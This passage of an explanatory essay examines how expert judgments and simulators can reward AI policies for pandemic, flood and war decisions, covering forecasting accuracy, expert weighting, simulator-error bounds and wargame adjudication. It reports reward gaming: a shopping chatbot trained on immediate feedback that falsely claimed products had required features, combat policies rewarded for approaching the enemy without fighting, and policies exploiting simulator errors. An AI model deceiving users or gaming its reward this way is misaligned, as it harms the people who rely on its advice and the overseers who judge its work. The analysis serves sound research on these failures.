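The best-known test of experts on war and politics is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who took part anonymously and did not compete. A typical question, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and asked for the likelihood of each on a scale from 0 to 10. According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same.

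Kahneman and Klein took these results to mean that long-term political forecasting is impossible. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts struggled to beat experts from other fields, but the original study contained no evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead.

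In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) reports that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. On the 25-year proliferation questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The score is the chance that a forecaster rated a country that did go nuclear as likelier to do so than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The specialists' lead also grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

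This is the strongest result in favour of experts in any field close to nuclear strategy, but the samples were small and many of the questions were easy. Tetlock and Karvetski's team concede, for example, that it took no special insight to rate Pakistan a greater proliferation risk than Ireland. They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022, but it would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out. The specialists' good record therefore depends partly on the absence of nuclear war, the event that nuclear strategists plan for.

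Regular scoring seems to improve forecasts. From 2011, a US intelligence agency ran a forecasting contest with more than 200 questions, such as whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash in the East China Sea. *Forecasting Tournaments* reports that the best method of combining forecasts used by the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Training against common biases and working in teams each improved accuracy by about 10%. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite groups, and their lead did not shrink the next year. All of this depended on the questions being answered soon enough for the organisers to keep score.

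### How well experts forecast COVID-19

Two survey studies from early 2020 recorded what experts expected of the COVID-19 pandemic when it had barely begun. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American infectious-disease modellers 13 times between February and May. Forty-one modellers took part, about 19 in each survey, and the researchers averaged their probabilities into one forecast.

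In mid-March 2020, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the experts' pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. The count reached 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000, so the experts were much closer on the most important question.

The experts did worse when forecasting the number of cases a week ahead. In the first four surveys, the pool's middle estimate was on average 51% too low, but its average error fell to 2.5% in the remaining nine. This improvement fits Kahneman and Klein's account, since the experts began to receive weekly feedback on 9 March, though more testing and slower growth in cases may also have helped.

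*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts made in April 2020 by 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone made four forecasts for the end of the year, each with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

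| | Experts | Public | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths (median forecast) | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections (median forecast) | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Ranges that contained the answer, out of 4 (average) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3 if confidence were accurate |

The experts were more accurate than the public on all four questions but still far too confident. Recchia and colleagues found the same overconfidence in McAndrew and Reich's survey of 16–17 March. The number of US cases on 29 March was 139,061, which exceeded the highest figure that 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible. By contrast, McAndrew and Reich's pooled 90% ranges for the coming week contained the true count every time, partly because pooling the forecasts of people who disagree produces a wide range.

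A designer can't correct expert forecasts just by raising them, because experts underestimate some epidemics and overestimate others. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which four of seven "best case" predictions were higher than the final death toll. Experts also don't consistently outperform computer models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier comparisons, in which people tended to predict cases better than the models did. In the two comparisons on COVID-19, they predicted deaths less accurately than the combined models.

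Grading a lockdown plan requires forecasting the difference the plan makes, which is harder. McAndrew and Reich came close to asking experts for such a forecast. In early May, their experts predicted that Texas would have 1,358 new cases a day by mid-June if it kept loosening restrictions, and 825 if it did not. Texas kept loosening them, and the first prediction proved about 23% too low. Nobody can check the second, because Texas did not take that course. The experts' estimate of the restrictions' effect, 533 cases a day, therefore remains untested, although a reward would depend on it.

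### A tournament on catastrophic risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who forecast well in the short run hold distinctive views about catastrophes. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). About half were superforecasters and half were specialists in subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). They first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then with the other group, and could revise their forecasts after each round.

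Specialists and superforecasters still gave very different forecasts after four months of discussion. For example, the specialists' median probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 10.25%, while the superforecasters' was 4%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's forecasts much, even with rewards for good arguments.

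By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Specialists did better on artificial intelligence, giving an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four tests, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. They did worse on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The 2024 price was $7.50 a kilogram, and specialists had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

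Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. This reflects less badly on them than it may seem, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a pandemic is right in most years, but it does not help anyone plan for one. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule.

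The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Designers therefore cannot use short-run accuracy to choose between training on the specialists' judgments and training on the superforecasters'. The choice still matters, because training on the specialists' probabilities would favor a policy that spends more on preventing pandemics.

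### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Even so, some experts may deserve more weight than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the most widely used way to find them, known as the classical model, and set it out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. It usually works as follows:

1. The analyst writes about ten questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, and the experts don't. Flood planners might estimate the peak heights of particular past floods.
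2. For each question, every expert gives three figures. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. The three figures divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much as this one did.
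4. The *information score* is higher the narrower an expert's ranges are.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.
6. The experts answer the questions that matter in the same format, and the analyst averages their probabilities using the weights.

If s is the share of true answers in a band, p the share that should be there, r the band's share of the whole plausible range, and N the number of questions, then

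calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

information = Σ p ln(p ÷ r), averaged over the questions

Suppose two flood planners answer ten questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and each planner gives similar figures every time:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 3, 3 |
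| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Typical figures | 20, 40, 70 | 30, 40, 55 |
| Information | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Calibration × information | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Share of the weight | 81% | 19% |

Planner B is more precise but too often wrong, so A gets most of the weight. But if one of the three answers above B's highest figure had fallen in the band below it, B's calibration would have been 0.31 and B would have received 53% of the weight.

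Researchers disagree about how well such scores predict performance on new questions. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that evaluations of the model had often tested the weighted panel on the same questions that set its weights. In response, Abigail Colson and Cooke in 2017 set the weights using some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The performance-weighted panels usually beat equally weighted ones. McAndrew and Reich found no significant gain from performance weights among their COVID-19 experts, because the experts who did well in one survey did not reliably do well in the next.

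Colson and Cooke's held-back questions also had known answers, so their test cannot show that the weights work for questions nobody can check. The weights could plausibly still work there, because giving ranges that are too narrow may be a general habit that shows up on any question. Tetlock's long-range study offers some indirect support, since accuracy declined more slowly on the topics where specialists already had a short-range advantage. But an expert can be well calibrated about past floods and still have a wrong theory of how people behave in a much larger one. In a training loop, it is safer to use Cooke's scores to exclude badly calibrated experts than to let one or two good scorers determine the reward.

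### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

When the true answer will never be known, an analyst can still compare experts with one another. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to do this. The simplest pays people when their answers match, but it discourages them from using special knowledge. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because that is what others will write.

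Reciprocal scoring is meant to reduce this problem. Researchers divide experts into random groups and pay a group's members more the closer their median answer comes to another group's median. If the experts expect the other group's errors to cancel out, their best strategy is to work out the truth. In an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, participants who were told they would earn most by predicting superforecasters' forecasts were more accurate than people without any such incentive. A second study used the method to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths different policies would prevent, a question whose answers cannot be checked against a known answer. Lehmann considers these results promising but concludes that the evidence for the whole family of methods is too weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because respondents rarely understand how the payments work.

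Peer prediction scores each expert by how their reports relate statistically to other experts' reports. In theory, experts score best by being honest if everyone else is honest. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) points out that dishonest strategies can also be stable, and that participants in one experiment settled on them more often than on honesty.

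Their alternative, surrogate scoring, treats a colleague's report as an unreliable answer key and corrects for its errors. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer. Let a be the chance that the colleague says no when the truth is yes, and b the chance of yes when the truth is no. If a forecast would earn Y when the truth is yes and N when it is no, its surrogate score is

[(1 − b)Y − aN] ÷ (1 − a − b) if the colleague says yes

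[(1 − a)N − bY] ÷ (1 − a − b) if the colleague says no

Under a common scoring rule, 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, a 90% forecast scores 0.99 if the truth is yes and 0.19 if it is no. If a colleague's answer stands in for the outcome and is wrong 20% of the time either way, the surrogate scores, which adjust for that error rate, are 1.26 if the colleague says yes and −0.08 if the colleague says no. When the truth is yes, the colleague says yes 80% of the time, so the surrogate score averages 0.99, the same score the true outcome would give.

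Nobody knows a and b in advance, so Liu and Chen estimate them from many reports and from knowing whether yes or no is more often the true answer. On seven sets of human judgments with known answers, their scores ranked people much as scoring against the true answers did. Such methods can detect experts who guess, make little effort or make unusual errors that others don't share, so they could help remove careless graders from a panel.

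Scores based on agreement between experts cannot detect an error that all the experts share. The correction for a colleague's mistakes works only if, given the truth, those mistakes are independent of the expert's. If the truth is no and both make the same mistake, the 90% forecast of yes earns 1.26 instead of 0.19. If a whole panel relied on one theory of how nuclear crises escalate, its reports would be the same whether the theory was right or wrong, so no formula that used only those reports could reveal the error. In the March 2020 survey, 15 of the 18 modellers ruled out the number of cases that followed, so a score based on agreement would probably have penalised the three who did not.

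### What written reasons reveal

Experts can also explain their judgments, and the quality of an explanation may show whether to trust the judgment. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested this on 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from the intelligence agency's tournament. They defined 60 features of reasoning, such as using data on past cases or oversimplifying, and had a language model mark each explanation on all 60. A statistical model then combined the marks into one score.

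The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for a single forecast and 0.51 for a forecaster's whole season, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A season of explanations is therefore much more useful for judging a forecaster than a single explanation is for judging whether its forecast is right. The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous year was a better guide than the score, but that record seldom exists for rare crises.

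In one set of forecasts, human ratings of explanation quality correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the language model's automated score of the same explanations. The human ratings rose strongly with the length of an explanation, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. In a second set, human ratings did about as well as the automated score on single forecasts, so the gap may depend on who does the rating and what they look for. The preference for length is still a concern for any training loop in which experts grade written plans, because a policy could raise its reward simply by writing more.

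The automated score also performed nearly as well on the second set of forecasts, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46. But the researchers had fitted it to questions that resolved within weeks or months, and nobody can check whether the same features mark good reasoning about a nuclear crisis. The score could help designers choose which experts to ask. Using it as a reward would be riskier, because a policy could learn to write like a careful forecaster without making better decisions.

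## How errors in a simulator shape the policy

Even an expert with excellent judgment will approve a bad plan if the simulator wrongly shows it working. Suppose a government tells people to keep apart during an epidemic, and everyone who complies has 70% fewer contacts. Without restrictions, each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, a figure called the reproduction number. With the rule in force, it becomes roughly

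reproduction number = 2.5 × (1 − 0.7 × share of people who comply)

The outbreak shrinks only if more than 86% of people comply. Each case infects an average of 0.925 other people at 90% compliance and 1.45 at 60%. Starting from 100 cases and ignoring immunity, the tenth round of infection would bring about 46 new cases at 90% compliance and about 4,100 at 60%.

If the simulator's designers assumed 90% and the true figure is 60%, experts who watch the simulated outbreak fade may all wrongly approve of the rule.

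This error affects the policy in two ways. First, the policy trains in an inaccurate simulator, so it learns that the rule ends outbreaks and gets no practice with one that keeps growing. This happens even when a formula computes the reward and no expert is involved. Second, the experts grade consequences that would not have happened, so the reward model learns to give the rule a high score. If the reward model learned to score the rule itself rather than the course of the outbreak, the experts will have to grade again, in addition to correcting the compliance figure and retraining the policy.

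### What PandemicSimulator assumes

PandemicSimulator, the program that runs Kompella and colleagues' simulated town, assumes even higher compliance. Each resident has a 99% chance of following the rules in any given hour. The paper gives a source or a reason for most of its figures, but not for this one.

The program moves the residents hour by hour between 300 homes and the town's offices, school, shops, hair salons and hospital, according to their age and work. Each type of place has its own rate of contact between people. An hourly contact with an infectious person carries an average infection risk of 3%, so ten such contacts in a day carry a combined risk of about 26%. Once infected, a resident passes through the stages of the disease at rates taken mostly from published studies. The figures for behaviour have weaker support, and Kompella and colleagues describe the contact rates, the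 testing rates and the effect of better hygiene as their "best guess".

The policy controls only the stage of restrictions. In the strictest stage, schools, offices, hair salons and retail stores close, gatherings are banned, people are told to wear masks, and the remaining contacts are cut by 70%.

The researchers fitted the simulator to real data by adjusting one number, the average infection risk per contact, until simulated deaths peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. They tried values from 1% to 3% and chose 3%, the top of the range, so a higher value might have fitted better. Many other combinations of contact rates and compliance could have produced a peak on day 30, and they could imply different effects for a lockdown.

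The simulator leaves out vaccines, better treatments and any decline in compliance as people tire of restrictions. *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control* (Roy, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions other changes that a pandemic model can miss, such as visitors arriving for a local event or a new drug that suddenly lowers the death rate. The economy appears only as a penalty for each stage, which is a problem with the reward more than with the simulated disease.

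Kompella and colleagues checked how the epidemic changed when they varied infection risk, contact rates and the size of gatherings, but did not report the same check for compliance. They also tested the trained policy in a simulated town of 10,000, where it still worked well, which is evidence that the policy does not depend on the size of the town. However, the simulation of the larger town used the same assumptions about behaviour. They warn that the simulator's free parameters can dramatically change its results, and that anyone using it for real decisions would first have to fit it to local data with local experts.

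### Why training finds the favourable errors

Training keeps whichever policy scores best, so it favors policies that the simulator overrates, even if the simulator's errors are as likely to make a policy look worse as better. Suppose ten lockdown rules are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of one point. The rule with the highest score will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Searching through more rules increases this overestimate, to about 3.2 points for 1,000 rules.

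Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this the simulation optimisation bias in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They use a standard inequality to show that the best score found on a random sample of simulator settings is, on average, at least as high as the best score any policy could really achieve. Picking the policy with the highest score tends to pick one that the errors favour, even if the errors favour no policy in advance.

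A policy that acts repeatedly can also steer towards situations where the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. A pandemic simulator could model age, hospital stays and test delays correctly, yet a policy trained in it could be useless because one compliance figure is wrong.

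*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable in principle. The proof compares two models of the same task, such as a simulator and the real world. Unless the models rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This holds whenever policies can vary continuously, even among nearly optimal policies. However, the proof covers only tasks with finitely many situations and actions. It also does not establish whether training will choose the wrong policy of such a pair, and a reversal may be too small to matter.

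### How wrong the estimated value can be

A result called the simulation lemma limits how large the damage can be. It compares a policy's *value*, the total reward it can expect, in the simulator and in the real world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its most exact form:

error in value ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − q) ÷ [1 − γ(1 − p)]

As before, γ sets how much future steps count. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the highest possible value is 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The largest error in the reward for one step is q, and the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next situation is p. For example, if the hospital has a 6% chance of filling up tomorrow and the simulator puts it at 5% but is otherwise right, the error in that situation is 1%.

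The bound follows from how quickly the two worlds can drift apart. They start in the same situation, and at each step they keep at least 1 − p of the probability they still have in common. With p at 1%, they may share as little as 37% after 100 steps. The bound assumes the worst, that the policy earns full reward wherever the real world differs from the simulator and none in the simulator, or the reverse. If the rewards themselves are correct, it gives these limits:

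| Error in simulated transitions (p) | γ = 0.9, looking about 10 steps ahead | γ = 0.99, looking about 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% of the highest possible value | 9% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% |

Kompella and colleagues trained with γ at 0.99 and one decision a day, so a 1% daily error in the simulator could make a policy's estimated value wrong by half of the highest possible value. The actual error may be far smaller, but Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds that reaches this bound, so no tighter general bound exists. The older form of the lemma gives a bound of 99% of the highest possible value. For a 5% daily error, it gives nearly five times that value, which is too large to be useful.

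A policy chosen because it does best in the simulator can perform worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

Errors in the reward usually do less harm than errors in the transitions when a policy looks far ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the older bound grows with the square of the planning horizon for transition errors, but only linearly for reward errors. With expert graders in the loop, however, transition errors also cause reward errors.

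Planning less far ahead can limit the damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the bound into a "safe horizon", within which one policy cannot be much better than another in the simulator and much worse in the real world. If a designer accepts reversals worth up to one day's full reward and p is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 days. However, planning only 11 days ahead would take little account of a second wave three months away.

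The bound depends on assumptions that crises rarely meet. The simulator and the real world must have the same situations and actions, the description of a situation must include everything that affects what happens next, and p must hold everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) relaxes the last requirement by averaging the error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator. But training changes which situations the policy visits, so an average measured before training may be too low afterwards. Both versions of the bound need an estimate of the transition error, which nobody can measure for a pandemic or a war that hasn't happened.

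### A firefight without cover and a flood with perfect sandbags

Combat simulators often leave out whole kinds of situations. In the prototype that Corbett describes, two squads of about ten soldiers fight in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California. The soldiers cannot enter the village's buildings or take cover in them. They also cannot call for artillery, use drones, or send a few of their squad ahead to find the enemy. The learning system receives only its own coordinates and those of its objective.

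Because the simulator does not model fire from windows, a policy trained in it could learn to cross a street where that fire would be deadly. An officer watching the simulated attack would see no shots from the windows and might approve. A human referee could account for the windows, but referees also make errors. Corbett accepts that this omission can change outcomes but still considers the simulator useful for estimating movement times, firing ranges and possible casualties.

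Training failed before the missing cover could matter. In four of the five training variants, the squad killed no enemies at all. Three of those four still earned high rewards, apparently from the small bonuses for moving closer to the enemy.

A flood simulator has a firmer basis because it can replay real water levels. *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels* (Sano, Casagrande and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for Lido di Venezia, an island with about 16,000 residents, on hourly tide records from 1983 to 2024. The policy chooses among placing sandbags, closing roads, opening shelters, evacuating a zone and continuing to monitor. Thresholds in the city's emergency plan automatically trigger alerts and full evacuations.

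The simulator uses real water levels but relies on simple assumptions to determine their consequences. It treats a zone as flooded when the height of its ground plus any protection is far enough below the water level, without calculating how the water flows. It omits MOSE, the mobile barrier that has protected the Venice lagoon since 2020. It also assumes that one delivery of sandbags can, within an hour, protect a whole residential zone against another 40 centimetres of water, and the paper cites no measurement for that figure.

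On 18 storms held back from training, the plan's automatic steps alone left people exposed to flooding for 2,424 person-hours per storm. A simple rule, chosen from 300 candidates, cut this to 308 by sending sandbags once, when the 12-hour forecast reached 120 centimetres. The learned policy cut it to 262, but the difference from the rule was within the margin of error, and the two had identical results in 16 of the 18 storms. With less certain forecasts and a limit of two sandbag deliveries, exposure rose to 645 for the rule and 673 for the policy.

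Both methods found the same solution, which depends on the sandbags working as assumed. If real sandbags held back only 20 centimetres, or took four hours to arrive, the policy and the rule could both fail, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Sano and colleagues plan to have emergency managers assess the policy's recommendations. They could question the 40-centimetre assumption if they know about it, but would have no reason to if they see only a map on which the zone stays dry.

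Other disaster simulators make similar simplifications. *JaxWildfire* (2025), a wildfire simulator for training firefighting policies, does not yet include the effects of humidity or temperature. *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (2025) finds that persistent panic nearly doubles the time a person needs to reach safety and that guidance from drones shortens it considerably. But in the simulation, everyone a drone reaches follows it to safety.

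### Showing judges the simulated outcome first

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to show judges the consequences of advice before they grade it. Otherwise, a system can raise its grade by making the advice sound better than it is. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The person acts on the system's advice, a language model serving as the world model simulates the outcome, and the judge then gives feedback.

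The formal argument distinguishes two estimates of how much the advice will benefit the person. The *foresight value* is the benefit expected based on what the person believes after talking to the system, so the system can raise it by misleading the person. The *hindsight value* is the benefit expected based on what the world model contains. The system's claims cannot change this value as long as the world model doesn't receive the conversation.

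Liang and colleagues also prove that judges who see enough of the outcome choose almost as if they had seen all of it. After N steps of hindsight, the part they have not seen can change the difference between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and daily rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after day 120 can add up to about 30, out of a possible total of 100, and those after day 500 to less than 1. A judge of a long epidemic would therefore need to see well beyond the first four months.

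To test the method, the researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers a low price. The chatbot knows the details of three products, but the customer has to ask for them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the judge and the world model, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

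The measure of true benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. One of the chatbots, based on Llama-2-7B, gave these results in the shopping task:

| When the judge gave feedback in training | Customer satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
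| After seeing the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were very pleased but usually bought the wrong product. Basing the feedback on hindsight removed most of the incentive to make false claims, even when a weaker model simulated the outcome.

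Two hundred people recruited online then tried shopping chatbots trained by the two methods. Immediately after the conversation, they rated the chatbots about equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained on hindsight. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. With the immediate-feedback chatbot, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the hindsight chatbot. The participants were not experts, and their ratings were used only to test the chatbots.

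This is good evidence that hindsight reduces the reward for misleading a judge. Liang and colleagues also argue that errors in the world model do no harm of this kind, because they do not depend on what the system tells the user, so "the AI has no incentive to distort them". Their argument holds for persuasion, but a policy for a crisis also chooses actions, and it can choose those whose consequences the simulator predicts to be better than they would be.

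In the compliance example, suppose that the government could instead close enough venues to cut everyone's contacts by 62%, whether or not they follow the distancing rule:

| | Reproduction number in the simulator (90% comply) | True reproduction number (60% comply) |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing rule | 0.925 | 1.45 |
| Closing venues | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Judges who see the simulated outcomes will prefer the distancing rule, which appears to end the outbreak slightly faster. Training will then make the policy choose it more often, even without any misleading claims. An expert judging in advance might have doubted that 90% of people would comply and chosen to close the venues. Hindsight makes the result worse here because it replaces the expert's justified doubt with the simulator's false assumption.

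The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it bounds only what judges miss by stopping early and assumes that the outcomes they see follow the same rules as real ones. The test with the smaller world model doesn't either, since the paper does not report whether that model's errors favoured particular advice. The shopping task also had a table of product details that determined whether a purchase was suitable, and no such table exists for the effects of a future lockdown.

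The method can also fail when judges see the outcome of only one option. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for $950 but did not mention another for $770. The customer learned that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but had no way to discover the cheaper one. Similarly, experts who see one successful lockdown may not realise that a milder one would also have worked.

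Hindsight is therefore worth using when the simulator predicts consequences better than the experts do. If nobody knows whether it does, designers could ask experts to grade each plan before and after seeing its simulated outcome. A large change in the grade would show that the experts and the simulator disagree about what the plan will do, so the designers would know which assumptions to check first.

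### Training on many simulators

Several methods correct a simulator with real data. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) adjusts the simulator's settings until the policy trained in it performs well in the real world. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) combines simulated experience with real experience. Dann and colleagues search for the policies whose simulated and real values differ most, then collect real data where the simulator is weakest. In their control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the most important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. None of these methods can correct a simulator of a crisis for which no real data exists.

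Without such data, designers can vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy cannot rely on one exact value. Muratore and colleagues trained policies for two balancing devices this way, and the policies worked on the real devices without further training. They assume in their analysis that the real device is one of the variations the simulator could have produced. If an epidemic simulator varied compliance only between 85% and 95%, the distancing rule would still keep the reproduction number at about 1 or below, and the policy would never train on 60%. A wider range would help, but a policy trained for the best average result can still fail at one end of the range, so some methods optimise for the worst case instead. Dann and colleagues note that those methods often need a known range of possible errors, which is not available for a model learned from data.

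Designers can also train the policy on several models, ideally built by separate teams. A policy that does well in all of them is less likely to depend on one team's mistake. The models' disagreement also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which can become a penalty:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement among the models

A larger λ makes the policy less likely to choose actions whose effects the models predict differently. Related methods penalise actions unlike those in the recorded data. In a new kind of crisis, almost every useful action may be unlike anything in the records, so a large penalty could lead the policy to repeat what governments did in past crises.

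None of these methods can detect an assumption that all the models share, because they compare simulated results only with other simulated results. If five models all assume 90% compliance, all five predict that the distancing rule will work. The average and worst results are both good, and the penalty for disagreement is close to zero. Varying the compliance figure fixes that error, but each run might still hold compliance constant. If real compliance started at 90% and fell by one percentage point a week, the outbreak would begin to grow again after about five weeks.

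Compliance may also depend on the policy itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* draws a parallel with the Lucas critique in economics, a 1976 warning that policies based on a model of past behaviour can fail because people adapt to the policy. People could tire of a long lockdown and stop complying, and residents who have repeatedly evacuated for storms that missed them could stay at home for the next one. Models fitted to the same earlier period would probably all fail to predict this, even if separate teams built them.

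A designer can vary an assumption only after somebody has noticed it, and experts are more likely to notice one if they read the list of assumptions than if they only grade simulated epidemics. For example, PandemicSimulator assumes 99% compliance. This figure appears in a table in the paper's appendix, where a specialist in public behaviour could question it. A panel that saw only the resulting epidemics would have much less reason to question the figure.

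## When referees decide what happens in the simulation

In many wargames and crisis exercises, an *adjudicator* decides what each move achieves, for example when a player threatens a blockade or asks an ally for troops. The adjudicator can be a person, a rulebook or an AI. These exercises have no program that computes the results and no table of assumptions for a specialist to question.

When a referee decides what happens in the simulation, expert judgment supplies both the consequences and the score. Suppose the referee and the grader both believe that early mobilisation deters an attack. The referee rules that the enemy backs down, the grader approves, and the policy learns to mobilise early. Because the ruling and the grade come from the same belief, their agreement is not independent evidence that early mobilisation works.

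### One move under four methods

In the 1820s, players of the Prussian war game Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgment because the rules were too slow, according to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026). Wargamers still use both approaches and mixtures of the two.

Suppose a player in a border crisis tries to persuade a neutral country to close its airspace to the enemy. The player claims a 60% chance of success and gives three reasons the move should work and one reason it might not. The move succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus a bonus reaches a target number. The die shows 10.

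Under **rigid** adjudication, a rulebook sets both numbers. In Epstein's version, the target depends on the player's claim:

target = (100 − claimed percentage) ÷ 5 + 1 = 9

The bonus is the number of reasons in favour minus the number against, which is 2 here. The total of 12 is higher than 9, so the neutral country closes its airspace.

A **semi-rigid** referee starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them, explaining why. This one decides that the three reasons are the same reason in different words and removes the bonus, but the roll of 10 still beats 9.

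A **free** referee sets the numbers without a rulebook and treats the 60% as another claim. Here the referee thinks the neutral country fears retaliation, so it sets the target at 12 with no bonus, and the move fails.

On a **panel**, several referees separately estimate the chance of success, and the median of their estimates is used. If four referees say 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, the chance is 65%, and a roll of 10 is enough.

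| Method | Lowest roll that succeeds | Chance of success | Result of a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 7 | 70% | Success |
| Semi-rigid | 9 | 60% | Success |
| Free | 12 | 45% | Failure |
| Panel | 8 | 65% | Success |

The airspace story and the semi-rigid ruling are invented, but the other numbers come from rulings in Epstein's experiment. In the military, rigid adjudication normally uses tables built from data, and a player's claim cannot change those tables.

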